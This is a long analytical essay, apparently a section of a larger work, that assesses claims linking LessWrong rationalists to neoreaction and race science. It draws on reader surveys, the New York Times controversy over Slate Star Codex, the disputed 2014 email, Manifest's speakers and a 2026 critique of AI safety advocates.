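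The count shows that Moldbug neglected Marx, but it is weaker evidence that he was avoiding him. A search for "Marx" misses passages that discuss communists, socialists or Lenin without using the word, and Sandifer herself allows that the silence might be contempt. Moldbug also traced modern progressivism to radical Protestantism, which gave him little reason to spend time on Marx. An essay in boundary 2 credits Sandifer with a more cautious version of the point, that Moldbug is so sure capitalism has no alternative that he can't take Marxism seriously as a living opponent. That certainty explains the low count at least as well as fear of Marx does. Neither explanation affects her criticism that he overlooks money, because it concerns a gap in his theory, not his motives.

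Sandifer's argument about Moldbug and Marx, even if entirely right, is not evidence about whether rationalists on LessWrong had become neoreactionaries.

### What Sandifer claimed about rationalists

Complaints that the book smeared Yudkowsky began before most people had read it, and he had raised the worry himself when news of it first got out. Sandifer replied within a week of the Kickstarter's launch, in Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*. She wrote that Yudkowsky "is not a neoreactionary", that he explicitly rejects the philosophy and is hostile to its worst beliefs, and that she would apologise for and try to correct any passage that suggested otherwise. She still called him a crackpot and the leader of a cult, but said she had needed someone in the book "who wasn't evil" and counted him among "the good guys". She argued that appearing in a book with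 neoreaction no more makes Yudkowsky a neoreactionary than appearing in it with the socialist novelist China Miéville makes Moldbug a socialist.

She did not withdraw the claim that the two groups overlapped "somewhat heavily". Her evidence was mostly a chain of personal connections. She cited Anissimov's career, Moldbug's comments on Overcoming Bias and Alexander's two essays, though she thought the FAQ got bogged down in detail. She also pointed out that Thiel had given money to both Moldbug and Yudkowsky, and that Moldbug had written against Yudkowsky with what she took to be the zeal of a former believer. She added that, according to "numerous people who were active in the community", a significant part of LessWrong in its busier days was vocally neoreactionary, and a larger part was happy to consider neoreactionary ideas seriously. She thought this was at least disproportionate compared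 with the rest of the world.

These connections are poor evidence of shared beliefs, because a rich investor can fund two people who disagree, and Alexander appears in the chain largely because he argued with neoreactionaries. The claim about LessWrong's membership goes much further but has the weakest support, because Sandifer named none of the people whose accounts she relied on.

Her later statements are less careful. In 2016 she wrote that Roko's basilisk "didn't actually freak out a huge number of people", but in 2022 she told Current Affairs that Yudkowsky's followers, broadly speaking, had "an epic meltdown-panic attack" over it. Her earlier statement fits the evidence better. Yarvin got his start on 2Blowhards, but she said in the interview that he got his initial readership on Overcoming Bias, and the book's original blurb, preserved on Bookrastinating, says that he got his start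 as a writer in the blog's comment section.

### What readers made of it

Readers understood Sandifer's claims about Yudkowsky quite differently. One Goodreads review of her book refers to the "three neo-reactionaries" and another to "three alt-right thinkers". Kit Power insists that Yudkowsky is not on the alt-right but says that he heavily influenced the other two, a causal claim that Sandifer's clarification doesn't make. A 2018 reviewer thought Yudkowsky arguably didn't belong in the book. Pavol Hardos, who liked the book, wrote that the link between the three men "never quite coheres, but it does rhyme". By 2024 another reader was using the book to explain why rationalist communities had been good recruiting grounds for the far right.

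These few self-selected reviews can't show which reading was most common, but they do show that some people who finished the book believed what Sandifer had expressly denied. She is partly responsible for this. Her title joins neoreaction to a LessWrong anecdote, and the blurb introduces Yudkowsky in the middle of a sentence about Yarvin, then says the "confluence" of such facts may be the doom of humanity.

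The blogger nydwracu, who was active in both circles, had predicted this. He complained on social media that the book was an attempt to slander rationalism by linking it to neoreaction. Sandifer called him a white nationalist and sent him a preview copy. He answered "lol" in her comments and said that he hardly cared about politics any more. He expected the book to feed a "false Yudkowsky-NRx narrative" even if it contained nothing but pictures of Teletubbies. Sandifer replied that she looked forward to a defence of Moldbug by someone who objected to arguments from "a mere constellation of associations". This was a fair criticism of Moldbug, whose history of the Cathedral relies heavily on such associations, but it didn't address nydwracu's complaint. nydwracu also said that about two thirds of rationalists had blocked him. The figure is a joke or a guess, but it suggests that someone could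 belong to both circles and still be unwelcome to most people in one of them.

Sandifer reports in *Basilisk a Reaction*, a round-up of early responses published by Eruditorum Press, that Yudkowsky publicly asked people to stop discussing the book, which he would refer to only as "CENSORED". She enjoyed the resemblance to his reaction to Roko. That approach had failed to limit attention in 2010 and was unlikely to work this time. The request was more sensible in another respect, because a book about an association between two groups benefits from every angry reply by a member of either.

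Other rationalists ignored the request. Sandifer had offered free copies to anyone in either camp who wanted to attack the book, and several wrote about it at length. The blogger nostalgebraist wrote a long series of Tumblr posts, which Sandifer called a mixed review and "a thoroughly good read". The posts prompted her to strengthen some passages in the manuscript. She thought a three-part review by psybersecurity made a serious effort to understand the book and had sensible reasons for disliking it. Another user, socialjusticemunchkin, parodied her style in a ten-part review with the ninth part missing, a joke about an instalment that Moldbug never wrote. Sandifer chose which replies to include and how to describe them, but she had little reason to invent careful replies from people she was mocking.

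In a later StoryGraph review of Graham and Sandifer's *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, mesh_cos recalled avoiding the book as a student after hearing that it deliberately misread rationalists to equate them with the far right. Years later mesh_cos found it "wasn't so bad", but objected that Sandifer lavished attention on Land's prose while sneering at Yudkowsky, who seemed much less awful. mesh_cos also accused her of quoting Yudkowsky's admission that he had handled Roko's post badly while omitting his explanation of why he had been angry.

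### The claim from the right

Breitbart had published the causal claim in March 2016, five weeks before the Kickstarter opened. In a friendly guide to the alt-right, Allum Bokhari and Milo Yiannopoulos wrote that neoreaction had grown by accident out of debates on LessWrong. They presented it as the natural product of a forum that taught people to set aside social pressure and other people's feelings when reasoning. LessWrong members answered that neoreactionaries had only ever been a tiny minority there.

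Breitbart's account conflicts with the chronology, since Moldbug began Unqualified Reservations in 2007, two years before LessWrong existed. Neoreaction's founding texts therefore can't have come out of LessWrong's debates. A narrower claim, that some later neoreactionaries found the movement through LessWrong, is quite likely true, since at least one user said he had discovered it there. Bokhari and Yiannopoulos also had a reason to like the story, because it traced a movement they admired back to fearless reasoning. Critics on the left told a similar story, but their agreement doesn't make it better supported.

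### What the surveys show

LessWrong's regular reader surveys are the best check on how many of its readers were neoreactionaries. In 2012, 30 of 1,195 respondents (2.5 per cent) chose "reactionary" as their politics, and 19 wrote in "Moldbuggian". Together, the two groups included at most 49 people, or 4.1 per cent. In 2014, 29 of 1,503 (1.9 per cent) chose "neoreactionary", and in 2016, 28 of 3,060 (0.9 per cent) did.

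The number of people who chose the label hardly changed while the number of respondents more than doubled, so the falling percentage doesn't show that neoreactionaries were leaving. The 2016 survey also covered a wider group because it sought out former users. The label had changed after 2012 from "reactionary" to the narrower "neoreactionary".

The survey was voluntary, and neoreactionaries may have been less willing than others to fill it in. But their true share in 2014 could have been 10 per cent only if they were between five and six times less likely to respond than everyone else. Respondents also chose their own labels, so someone who agreed with half of Moldbug's views might have ticked "libertarian" or "conservative". Nor does the label cover people who rejected the movement but accepted some of its claims, for instance about race.

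The surveys also counted readers, whereas Sandifer was talking about who was vocal. Two per cent of readers can write a much larger share of the comments, especially in threads about their own movement, and a regular visitor would remember those comments. So the figures are strong evidence against the idea that a large part of LessWrong was neoreactionary, but weaker evidence against the impression that neoreactionaries were conspicuous there. They are not evidence for or against her other claim, that many more members were willing to listen.

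They also don't refute her claim that the proportion was unusually high. Doing so would require knowing how common neoreactionaries were in the general population, which no survey measured. They were certainly very rare. If Alexander is right that the whole movement was a few hundred people, the 29 who answered in 2014 could have been a tenth of it.

A LessWrong commenter used invented numbers to explain why both sides could feel sure of themselves. Suppose the world contains 10 neoreactionaries and 10,000 liberals, and that 5 of the neoreactionaries and 500 of the liberals read a certain site. A neoreactionary is then ten times as likely as a liberal to read it (50 per cent against 5 per cent), yet neoreactionaries make up only about 1 per cent of its readers. Someone who studies neoreaction will therefore keep coming across the site, even though its readers will hardly ever meet a neoreactionary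 there. The example does not show how the five came to be neoreactionaries, and they may have held those views before they found the site.

The nearest current equivalent is the 2025 survey of readers of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's successor to Slate Star Codex. Of 5,975 respondents, 7.4 per cent had a favourable view of Donald Trump, who had won about half of the American vote the previous November. Many readers live outside the United States, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large. Trump's supporters are also a poor proxy for neoreactionaries, many of whom distrusted populists.

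## Disputes over race and intelligence, 2014 to 2026

Few rationalists called themselves neoreactionaries, but a person can reject monarchy and still accept what many neoreactionaries say about race. Supporters of the view that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence call it human biodiversity, or HBD. From 2014 onwards, a growing share of the criticism of rationalists concerned HBD, and most of that criticism concerned Scott Alexander.

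Sandifer made the accusation most sharply after her book, in remarks reproduced on the Miniver blog. She places Alexander in a subgroup of the LessWrong community "seduced" by pseudoscience about race, which she says should be dismissed just as climate denial is. She grants that he may be the innocent speculator he appears to be, but says this hardly matters because white supremacists exploit the community's tolerance whatever its members intend. In a separate essay, "The Beigeness, or How to Kill People with Bad Writing", she argues that Alexander's style makes the problem worse, because his posts make readers feel they are thinking hard about serious things while their length makes the worst claims difficult to find.

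This version of the accusation is strong because it doesn't require anyone to be a secret racist. If a forum's members answer every claim politely and treat disgust as a failure of reasoning, they give a recruiter an attentive audience he would struggle to find elsewhere.

Rationalists' defence is that discussing a claim is not endorsing it. They argue that people can't know an idea is wrong until they have examined it, and that if it can't be discussed in respectable forums, curious people will turn to those who believe it. Rationalists can also point out that two thirds of respondents to LessWrong's 2014 survey called themselves liberals or social democrats, so the site would have been an unpromising place to recruit for neoreaction.

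How much attention HBD deserves depends partly on the science. Genes account for some of the variation in test scores among people of the same ancestry, but that doesn't explain why two groups have different averages. The geneticist Richard Lewontin illustrated this with seeds. If one handful from a mixed bag is sown in rich soil and another in poor soil, genes will explain why some plants in each plot are taller than their neighbours, but the soil will explain the whole difference in average height between the plots. Racial groups differ in schooling, wealth and health, all of which affect test scores. Researchers can now predict a little of a person's educational success from DNA, but the predictions work much less well outside the mostly European populations studied, so they can't settle what causes the gaps between racial groups. There is no good evidence that genes contribute to those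 gaps, although nobody has shown that their contribution is exactly zero.

### What LessWrong's readers thought

In LessWrong's 2014 survey, 1,321 people rated their belief in or agreement with HBD on a scale from 1 ("bad") to 5 ("great"), according to *2014 Survey Results*. The mean was 2.93, slightly below the midpoint. At least a quarter of them gave it 2 or less, and at least a quarter gave it 4 or 5.

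At least 330 survey respondents therefore rated HBD favourably, more than ten times the 29 who called themselves neoreactionaries. So pointing to the small number of neoreactionaries does not rebut the complaint about race.

It is much harder to say what those 330 people believed. One might have meant that races differ genetically in intelligence, another that populations differ in traits like lactose tolerance, and a third that scientists should be free to study the subject. A rating of 3 could have come from someone who was undecided or had never heard the term. Most respondents probably recognised it as a political label, since people who rated HBD highly tended to rate feminism and social justice lower, with correlations of −0.36 and −0.34. These moderate correlations would be odd if respondents had taken the phrase to mean only that humans vary.

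The same respondents gave immigration an average of 4.00 and feminism 3.67, very different from the answers a white nationalist readership would give. But no one asked a comparable group outside LessWrong the HBD question, so the survey can't show whether people who already liked the idea were drawn to the site, whether people came to like it there, or whether such people were no more common there than on other forums full of young programmers.

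### The Culture War thread

Much of the argument about race took place on the Slate Star Codex forum on Reddit, whose moderators confined political quarrels to a weekly "Culture War" thread. In February 2019 Alexander announced that he had asked them to end it. He said people who blamed him for the thread had harassed him and were wrong to think it consisted of neo-Nazis. In his survey, 7 per cent of participants identified as alt-right. The regulars moved to a new forum, The Motte, which did not carry his blog's name.

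One former participant later described this alt-right minority in a discussion on the forum of effective altruism, a charity movement that overlaps with the rationalists. A critical essay by the philosopher David Thorstad had prompted the discussion (Thorstad, in *Human biodiversity part 4 astral codex ten*). The participant remembered a regular Slate Star Codex commenter with an openly antisemitic username who bluntly explained the alt-right's strategy for recruiting rationalists. The participant says other readers prided themselves so much on judging arguments separately from the people making them that they couldn't take in what the commenter was telling them.

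This is the most direct support for Sandifer's claim about recruitment, though it is one person's memory. It suggests that somebody was trying to recruit there, but not whether they succeeded. Letting such people stay also affected the participant, who drew away from the community around 2020 partly because of them.

### The New York Times article

Cade Metz's article about Slate Star Codex, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", appeared in the New York Times on 13 February 2021, three weeks after Alexander revealed his full name. Metz called the blog a window into the Silicon Valley psyche. He wrote that its voices included white supremacists and neo-fascists, and cited the economist David Friedman's remark that the only people who struggled to be heard there were "social justice warriors".

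The most disputed passage concerned Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that proposed a link between race and IQ. Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself" with Murray in one post, and in another had pointed out Murray's belief that Black people are genetically less intelligent than white people. Alexander replied in *Statement on New York Times Article* that he had agreed with Murray about something unrelated. In the post, he had argued that a 55-year-old trucker in Kentucky cannot simply learn to code, and had written that he and Murray both favoured a basic income. He called the implication that he shared Murray's views on race "a weirdly brazen type of falsehood".

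The paragraph he quotes is about class and poverty, which supports his account. The Miniver blog replies that treating Murray as credible at all shows catastrophically bad judgement. It also notes that in 2017 Alexander called "hereditarian left" about as close to a useful label for himself as he was going to get. The article he was discussing held that genes help to explain differences between individuals of similar ancestry, and that such differences don't make anybody inferior. Someone can accept both claims and reject HBD, so the label is weak evidence about his views on race.

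The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had spent many hours helping Metz with the story. In *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson (2021) found no false statements in the story but objected to what Metz had insinuated and left out. For example, Metz mentioned that Alexander had once linked to Nick Land's blog, but not that he did so before Land turned to neoreaction.

Aaronson also objected that Metz had presented rationalism only as a way into the alt-right. He argued that it can also lead people out, because it teaches those who catch the mainstream press in an error to keep judging each question separately instead of adopting a rival worldview wholesale. He credited Alexander with persuading some readers not to vote for Trump, and thought Alexander could do so because he treated right-wing views more charitably than many people think they deserve. He conceded, half joking, that the gateway theory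 is "100% correct" in one sense, since some people who learn to think for themselves will think bad things. Nobody has counted how many people rationalism has led into or out of the alt-right. Aaronson had anecdotes about people leaving, and Metz's evidence was mostly about who was present in rationalist circles.

Metz's claim about Silicon Valley is weaker. About 8,000 people answered Alexander's 2020 reader survey, and some 40 per cent of his readers worked with computers. The computer industry employs nearly 400,000 people in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, so even if his true readership was several times larger, most of the industry never read him. Metz could cite some powerful admirers of the blog, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but they may have ignored its comment section.

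*The Framers and the Framed*, an essay on the Scholar's Stage blog, criticises people in this dispute for arguing about half a dozen questions at once, including whether the Times should have used Alexander's name and whether Metz misrepresented the blog. These two questions can easily have different answers. One commenter on Thorstad's essay, a former admirer who had followed Alexander closely, allowed that the article might have been unfair in its methods but thought that it left readers with a true impression, namely that Alexander was very sceptical of feminism, had white nationalists among his followers and was sympathetic to genetic explanations of racial differences.

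### The 2014 email

Soon after the article came out, Topher Brennan, a former acquaintance of Alexander's, published an email that he said Alexander had sent him in 2014. Brennan said he did so because Alexander was accusing Metz of dishonesty while being dishonest about his own history with the far right. The email includes a request never to tell anyone what it says about HBD, but Brennan said he had not promised secrecy before receiving it.

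Alexander has not publicly confirmed that he wrote the email, and he declined to comment when a critic asked him whether it was genuine. Kiera Havens, quoted on the Miniver blog, says he posted a "categorical denial" on another of his websites, but people who looked for a credible denial of this particular email found none. Most participants on both sides treat it as authentic, which is reasonable, though its authenticity has not been proven.

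In the text that the Miniver blog reprints, the writer says that HBD is "probably partially correct or at least very non-provably not-correct". A great many false ideas would also meet the second description. He calls neoreactionary writing "a vast stream of garbage with occasional nuggets of absolute gold" and gives several reasons for engaging with it. Posts about it bring his blog about five times the usual traffic. He wants to argue neoreactionaries out of monarchy and feudalism so that they keep what is correct, and he wants to spread the good parts of their thought. He says that becoming a reactionary himself would be "stupid" and would make it harder to reach everyone else. He also thinks his FAQ may have inspired some of the recent media interest in the movement.

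If the email is genuine, it is more damaging than anything Metz printed. It means that Alexander gave neoreactionaries a hearing partly because he hoped some of their ideas would spread, which readers of the FAQ could not have known. His complaint about the Murray passage also looks less innocent, because although Metz's evidence did not support the implication about race, that implication was closer to Alexander's private opinion in 2014 than his statement suggested.

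However, the email is poor evidence that Alexander was a secret neoreactionary, because its writer rejects the movement's political programme and wants its members to drop it. One small detail also fits the public record. The writer credits "Michael", presumably Anissimov, with telling him about a tenfold rise in crime over the past century, and cites a LessWrong thread from February 2014. The next month Alexander added his note about the weakness of the FAQ's Part 1, which covered crime.

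He seems to have held similar views later, and more openly. A commenter on Thorstad's essay observes that Alexander put "moderate probability" on some HBD views in a review of a book by the political writer Richard Hanania. The commenter suggests that even people who reject those views defend him because they think he followed the evidence as well as he could, and that nobody deserves condemnation for that. His critics answer that a writer with so many readers is responsible for whom he makes respectable, however honestly he reached his conclusions.

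Other commenters criticized Thorstad's case. One objected that he spent no time showing that Alexander's claims were false and only pointed out that they were outside the range of acceptable opinion. Another said Thorstad had taken seriously a joke post in which Alexander named Murray as his choice to run welfare policy. Readers who looked up the post disagreed about how much of it was a joke.

### The speakers at Manifest

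In June 2024 the dispute moved from blogs to Manifest, a forecasting conference mainly about prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The conference was held at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue owned by Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong. Yudkowsky and Alexander were among the featured guests. Guardian reporters and an anonymous attendee drew attention to other guests they considered racist.

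*My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* (2024), an attendee's account, calls the Guardian's article flawed but describes a kind of code in which people claimed an interest in "demographics", or asked a stranger's opinion of El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, to find out whether the stranger would welcome a conversation about race. This is one person's interpretation of small talk, but one would expect such reports if Sandifer were right.

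One of the organisers, Austin Chen, responded in *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* (2024). He listed 57 featured speakers and discussed seven who had attracted criticism, not all of it about race. He had invited Hanania, who says he has left an extremist past behind, because Hanania publicly supported prediction markets and had run a forecasting competition with Chen's company. Jonathan Anomaly had impressed him with a talk on the genetic screening of embryos. A co-founder had invited the physicist Stephen Hsu and the genetics writer Razib Khan. Chen found some of Hanania's posts on Twitter "quite distasteful" but defended every invitation. He thought that what speakers could add mattered more than whether they had discreditable pasts.

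This explains each invitation reasonably well but addresses their combined effect less well, which Chen himself had worried about. Months before the event, he and his colleagues discussed the danger of "evaporative cooling", in which edgy guests drive reasonable ones away and the remaining crowd becomes edgier. He tried to balance the list with people who were "warm, kind and gracious", and later thought he could have gone further. A professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank commented on Chen's post that he would normally be enthusiastic about Manifest but stays away because of such guests.

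A Black attendee wrote there that Hanania's presence had almost been a reason not to come, and described walking past as somebody asked Hanania why Black people "perform so poorly in so many domains". The attendee had fun, found many of the edgy guests very kind, and preferred a culture in which people can argue about such things, but asked others not to treat a Black person's alarm at these speakers as a lack of curiosity. Another commenter replied that a gap between group averages doesn't tell you how clever any one member is. That is true, but the attendee was talking about the motives of people who build careers on such gaps and want them to shape policy.

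The organisers made few changes. By Thorstad's count, Hanania, Hsu and the pseudonymous writer Cremieux spoke at Manifest in 2025, and Hsu, Khan and Cremieux spoke in 2026. Manifest is not an official rationalist event, and Chen's 57 names included many people with no connection to HBD. But after three years of complaints, the repeat invitations were deliberate.

### Richard Lynn's national IQ estimates

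In January 2025 Alexander wrote about HBD's most notorious data on Astral Codex Ten. Richard Lynn, a British psychologist who described himself as a scientific racist, had estimated the average IQ of nearly every country, with figures as low as about 60 for Malawi. Alexander acknowledged Lynn's racism and his habit of extrapolating from unrepresentative samples, but argued that low figures for poor countries need not be absurd or racist. He reasoned that anyone who thinks bad conditions explain why Black Americans score below white Americans on average has reason to expect still lower scores in Malawi, where nutrition, disease and schooling are much worse.

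The argument is sound, and it leads away from Lynn's belief in genetic causes, but it shows only that a low average is possible. Lynn's figures could still be badly wrong. For some countries he relied on small or unusual samples. When the psychologist Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the published studies of sub-Saharan Africans in 2010, they found an average of about 82, while Lynn and a co-author had put it below 70. An error that large matters a great deal to anyone using the numbers to compare countries. Alexander's essay could give readers a better understanding of environmental explanations but also too much confidence in Lynn's data, and Sandifer worries about that overconfidence.

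### The charge against AI safety advocates

On 16 September 2026 the software engineer Ian Duncan cited this history as a reason for caution about people who warn that AI could destroy humanity. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) opens with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic eight days earlier. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Duncan argues that the public has to understand the people giving such a warning in order to judge it realistically. He says that the loudest of them come from a subculture that "incubated" race science and an affection for autocracy, and that its alumni now work in the AI companies, the safety institutes and the foundations that decide what AI safety means.

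Duncan describes these people as a social scene of overlapping friendships, love affairs and funding, and denies that they form a secret society. He traces the scene's connections from a rationalist winter ceremony in Berkeley to Yarvin, whose ideas he says have come to fruition in the vice president's office. Sandifer used the same kind of evidence, with the same limits, in 2016.

How much the history should affect anyone's view of AI depends on what the advocates ask the public to take on trust. Duncan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than one in ten. Outsiders can't check that estimate, so they have to rely partly on his judgement. If his community has been too generous to weak claims about race because they were taboo, that is a reason to trust its collective judgement somewhat less, though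 it reveals little about Hubinger himself. The history has no bearing on experiments that other researchers can repeat. Duncan's concern about a small, close-knit group overseeing a powerful technology would also be just as serious if none of its members had written about race.
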